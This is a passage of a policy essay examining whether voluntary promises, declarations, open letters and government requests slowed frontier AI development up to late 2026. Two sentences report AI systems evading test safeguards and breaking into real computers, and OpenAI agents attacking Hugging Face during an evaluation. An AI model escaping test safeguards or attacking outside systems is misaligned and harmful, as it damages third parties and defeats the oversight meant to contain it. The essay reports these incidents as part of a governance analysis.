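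That is a good argument against having legislators choose the tests, but it does not show that each company should choose its own. Gallagher points to accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. Governments would decide the results they wanted, and licensed private organisations would compete to develop ways to achieve them. No such system exists. In March 2026 the White House instead asked Congress to override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

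California law also makes it easy for a developer to weaken its framework. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to convince the state. Europe's minimum standards and larger fines address part of the problem, but would still leave a company considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable.

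### The four questions applied to safety promises

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Yes | Yes, it had a new model ready | No, it released the model a week after publishing the limit | No restraint to explain |
| OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Doubtful, because SB 53 was in force | Yes | No, on its critics' reading of the framework | No restraint to explain |
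| Google and Deep Think, 2026 | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | Unclear, because it said it had run additional tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | Yes, for most of the period | Able, and increasingly tempted to continue | It never paused under the promise, then dropped it | No restraint to explain |
| Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse, since 2025 | Yes, at first | Able to skip the work, and tempted by its cost | Yes, it kept the safeguards | In part, through fear of blame for an attack |

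The last case is the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what a company did. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and made it much harder for users to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, and some customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless work. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without a policy very like the one it published, because the policy made the goal clear to everyone in the company.

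He helped create the policy and has an interest in crediting it, but he is frank about its failures and unsure whether this success justified the effort. The safeguards took up employees' time and annoyed some customers. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers during a long pause, and it had withdrawn the promise by the time its own forecasts met the research threshold.

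## Government declarations and public pressure to slow AI, up to December 2026

Companies' own promises were one of several attempts to restrain AI without a treaty. Governments have signed non-binding declarations about civilian AI since 2019. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, employees and eventually the heads of some leading companies have also called for development to slow down. In 2026 the US government held back some models by order and by request, which is a useful comparison with these declarations and appeals.

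### Declarations since 2019

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles stating that AI should respect human rights, be explainable and have somebody accountable for it. The European Union's AI Act later defined an AI system in nearly the OECD's words. But the principles are so general that it is hard to name a product a company dropped because of them.

Signatories to the Bletchley declaration of November 2023 agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models, and governments commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher. The institutes gave officials new expertise but no power to stop a model's release.

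Later summits moved away from safety. The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States joined the New Delhi declaration a year later, but Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* describes it as a non-binding agreement on principles of "inclusive, human-centred AI development".

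| Declaration | Who signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | 42 countries | Yes | No, but it endorsed a G20 version |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission | No | No |
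| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies at first | No | No |

Safety returned to the agenda in September 2026, after AI systems had evaded test safeguards and broken into real computers. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by leaders, called for mandatory testing before deployment. It also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement was not binding, and most of the companies the leaders had in mind are American or Chinese.

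President Trump rejected that approach the next day. He dismissed global control as a "globalist scheme" and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A week later, he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results.

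### The Paris Call and the UN's request

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the signatories as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign.

Other counts of the signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the list is still open, which probably explains most of the difference.

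The companies promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This is unusual because most of the weapons norms restricted only use. But the companies did not promise to use these mechanisms, and they set no level of danger at which they would. They accepted outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. If the European Union wrote that condition into law, the Paris Call would become much harder to ignore. The Call is not known to have changed any company's plans in its first month.

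On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His proposals included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and help for poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale".

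Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request. The United States has also already rejected global control of AI.

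### Do more declarations mean less influence?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale and Bologna, thinks the number of declarations is itself a problem. When governments issue more principles without more enforcement, he argues, each text has less influence on what people expect and do, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints more money without any growth in production. By 2019, researchers had counted 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. Floridi also warns that having many declarations can make people feel protected when they are not, which reduces the pressure for real regulation.

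The usual reply is that soft law prepares the way for binding law. Floridi agrees that it sometimes does. Decades of non-binding texts on data protection shaped Europe's privacy law, and the AI Act drew on principles from a project he led. He calls such soft law "iterative" and contrasts it with "substitutive" soft law, which takes the place of enforcement. He suggests looking for four signs that a text is iterative:

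- a date for review or expiry
- a stated plan and timetable for a binding rule
- duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting

A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive. Floridi thinks the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts are mostly substitutive, and that only the OECD principles arguably are not.

On these criteria, the two agreements of autumn 2026 are better than most. The Paris Call gives developers specific tasks, and the White House accord provides for outside auditors. But neither sets a timetable for binding rules. The accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

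Floridi's test may be too strict. The companies' promises at Seoul encouraged them to publish safety frameworks, and California and New York now require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Council of Europe also opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, although it concerns human rights and democracy and does not limit models' capabilities. Floridi answers that Europe's data protection law had a powerful regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, which are mostly missing internationally. That seems right. Declarations have helped where a legislature was already willing to act, but no legislature has authority over the whole world.

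His claim that each new declaration weakens the others is harder to test, because he gives no measurements of their influence. More leaders are talking about AI, which suggests that they have not stopped listening, though talking about it is much easier than restricting it.

### From the pause letter to *Pacing the Frontier*

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

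No leading company announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a short pause might have had little effect on its work. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk started an AI company, xAI, the same year, and it released a chatbot in November.

The biologists who asked for a moratorium on gene splicing in 1974 were more successful than the people who signed the 2023 letter on AI, partly because the biologists could do the experiments themselves and knew most of the others who could. Few of the people who signed the 2023 letter could have stopped a training run.

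The Future of Life Institute organised another statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The proposed ban had no end date, unlike the six-month pause, and the signatories did not specify how to measure public support.

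In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some of the signatories build the models, so they were much closer to the scientists of 1974. In 2018 Google's staff had asked the company to cancel a single contract, and it gave up the work. A government can't grant the 2026 request as quickly, because many of the tools do not exist yet.

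### What the polls asked

Polls in the United States have consistently found more support for caution than for speed. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Across different versions of the question, 58% to 61% were in favour and about a fifth were against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question with a neutral option and found 51% in favour, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Some of the support in the earlier poll was therefore probably weak.

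In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is strong evidence that Americans want some regulation, but many of the 80% may have been thinking of stolen data rather than superintelligence.

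The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines two quite different views, and someone who holds the first might accept development within a year. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research centre, reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

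None of these questions specified that another country would carry on if the respondent's own country stopped. Michael Horowitz's experiments on autonomous weapons suggest that this could matter a great deal, because Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when they read that others were doing so. The polls show what people would like if slowing down worked, but not how many would still want to slow down if China did not.

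### Amodei's calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had long argued that a careful company should stay near the front of the field and get companies to compete on safety. He changed his advice in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though he added that "Progress will still seem fast".

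Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that heads of AI companies pleaded with the UN to set controls on AI. At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Amodei proposed ways to verify what states were doing and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed.

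Critics doubted that Amodei was the right person to call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. Karpf argued that people should stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

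Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly met this objection by proposing legislation for the most advanced developers. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

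David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, but the proposed rules are aimed at the most advanced developers, so a small company would be little affected unless it caught up with them. A law that let officials stop Anthropic's own training would also take power away from Amodei, as Karpf wanted.

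### Did anyone slow down?

No leading company is known to have delayed a training run or a release because of the letters, the polls or Amodei's essays. Anthropic published the safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, about two months after the September essay. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were by then improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small delay could easily have gone unnoticed, since companies seldom announce release dates far ahead, but the pace of progress shows no sign that any company slowed down substantially.

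Companies have sometimes held a model back voluntarily. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce propaganda and spam. It released the model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay lasted nine months, but OpenAI was then mainly a research organisation and had no product that depended on GPT-2.

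The US government got results much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July. Export controls can cover foreigners who use a technology inside the United States as well as shipments abroad, so a company that sells a model over the internet would find it hard to comply without shutting out many of its customers. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

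An executive order that month had described the arrangement with AI companies as a "voluntary framework", under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argued that the framework had become a licensing system in practice. The administration has refused to publish information about how the framework works, so companies can't be sure what would satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether the delays made anyone safer.

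These delays were short and affected only access to finished models, but three years of open letters had not achieved even that. A request from a government that can also give orders is very different from a request by campaigners, even if both are voluntary on paper.

### The antitrust suit

Amodei wanted companies to slow down together because a company that slows down alone may lose customers. But agreements between rivals to produce less are highly suspect under competition law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

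The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, because American law lets each company decide to do so on its own, even after hearing that its competitors might do the same. Praise from several executives for one essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially if their companies kept releasing models. But a company that loses would owe triple damages, so lawyers may advise executives not to discuss a slowdown with one another at all.

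If AI developers agreed to delay models, good intentions would not necessarily protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge could treat the developers' agreement in the same way.

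Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could, for example, tell companies that they may share test results but may not agree on release dates.

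Companies face much less legal risk when they ask for a law. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. The suit therefore gives them another reason to take their requests to Congress rather than to each other. It also makes a voluntary slowdown less likely, because each company would have to slow down without assurance that the others would.

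### The four questions applied to slowing AI

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the full GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Able, but with little to gain | Yes, for nine months | In part, through low commercial value |
| Leading developers after the 2023 letter | Yes | Yes | No | No restraint to explain |
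| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 2026 | No, the government used export controls | Yes | It withdrew them for 19 days | Yes, through the government's order |
| OpenAI and GPT-5.6, 2026 | Yes, on paper | Yes | It limited the first release | Largely, through the government's power |
| Leading developers after Amodei's September call | Yes, of any limit on their pace | Yes | Not visibly | No restraint to explain |

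### Does the history of abandoned technology apply to AI?

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues that people have given up powerful technologies before, which those who think AI can't be slowed often deny. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In England, inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

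Critics reply that cost or weak demand explains many such cases. The United States, for example, spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aeroplane before cancelling it in 1961. The aeroplane was dangerous, but it was also expensive and hardly necessary once the country had long-range missiles. Nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence, because a bomb would have been valuable to many of the states that abandoned their programmes. But the United States pressed South Korea to stop in the 1970s, and other governments relied on an ally's protection or accepted a treaty. These cases are better evidence for the influence of diplomacy than for that of conscience.

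Maas accepts that money, political infighting and doubts about feasibility ended many projects, and he thinks moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure mattered in only a few. He also points out that once a country has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked. Unbuilt machines leave few traces, so historians probably miss some cases of restraint. But we can't tell from a list of abandoned projects how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went on to build. The sceptics' strongest claim, that restraint never happens, is wrong. Whether restraint is likely for AI depends on how closely AI resembles the cases where it succeeded.

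AI companies can sell their models long before reaching their final goals and use the revenue to train better ones, so stopping means giving up income they already have. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell along the way. Mirror bacteria fit this description.

Only a few companies train frontier models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips. This should make AI easier to restrict than many other technologies, because governments would have few businesses to watch. But the developers are mainly in the United States and China, which do not trust each other, and the American companies disagree about slowing down. In a group this small, one large company that refuses to slow down can undo much of the effect of the others' restraint. The gene-splicing scientists also had few people to persuade,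 but none of them was risking billions of dollars.

A large data centre would be hard to build in secret because it needs so much land and electricity, but it is much easier to hide what the computers inside are doing. The same chips can train a more powerful model or answer customers' questions, and from outside the two may look alike. Guterres had this kind of problem in mind when he warned that voluntary pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not work (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Inspectors could in principle check records of how the chips were used, but companies and governments would have to let them in. Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, leaving less to inspect.

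Moving first may bring a lasting advantage if AI helps to build the next generation of AI. In the fishing example from the start, each country earned 3 a season from mutual restraint, 5 from cheating once and 1 a season after retaliation. Holding back was therefore the better choice if *d*, the value of each season relative to the one before, was above one half. Now suppose that cheating has a probability *p* of putting the cheater so far ahead that the rival can never retaliate, and that the cheater then earns 3 every season afterwards. Holding back is now better only if *d* is above 1/(2 − *p*). If *p* is 90%, this threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, so only a very patient company would hold back. The numbers are invented, and competitors have so far repeatedly caught up with one another, but a company can be tempted by a permanent lead without being sure of getting it.

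Unlike gas stored in a warehouse, an AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack. A limit that could prevent such an attack would have to apply during development, when outsiders know least about what a company is doing.
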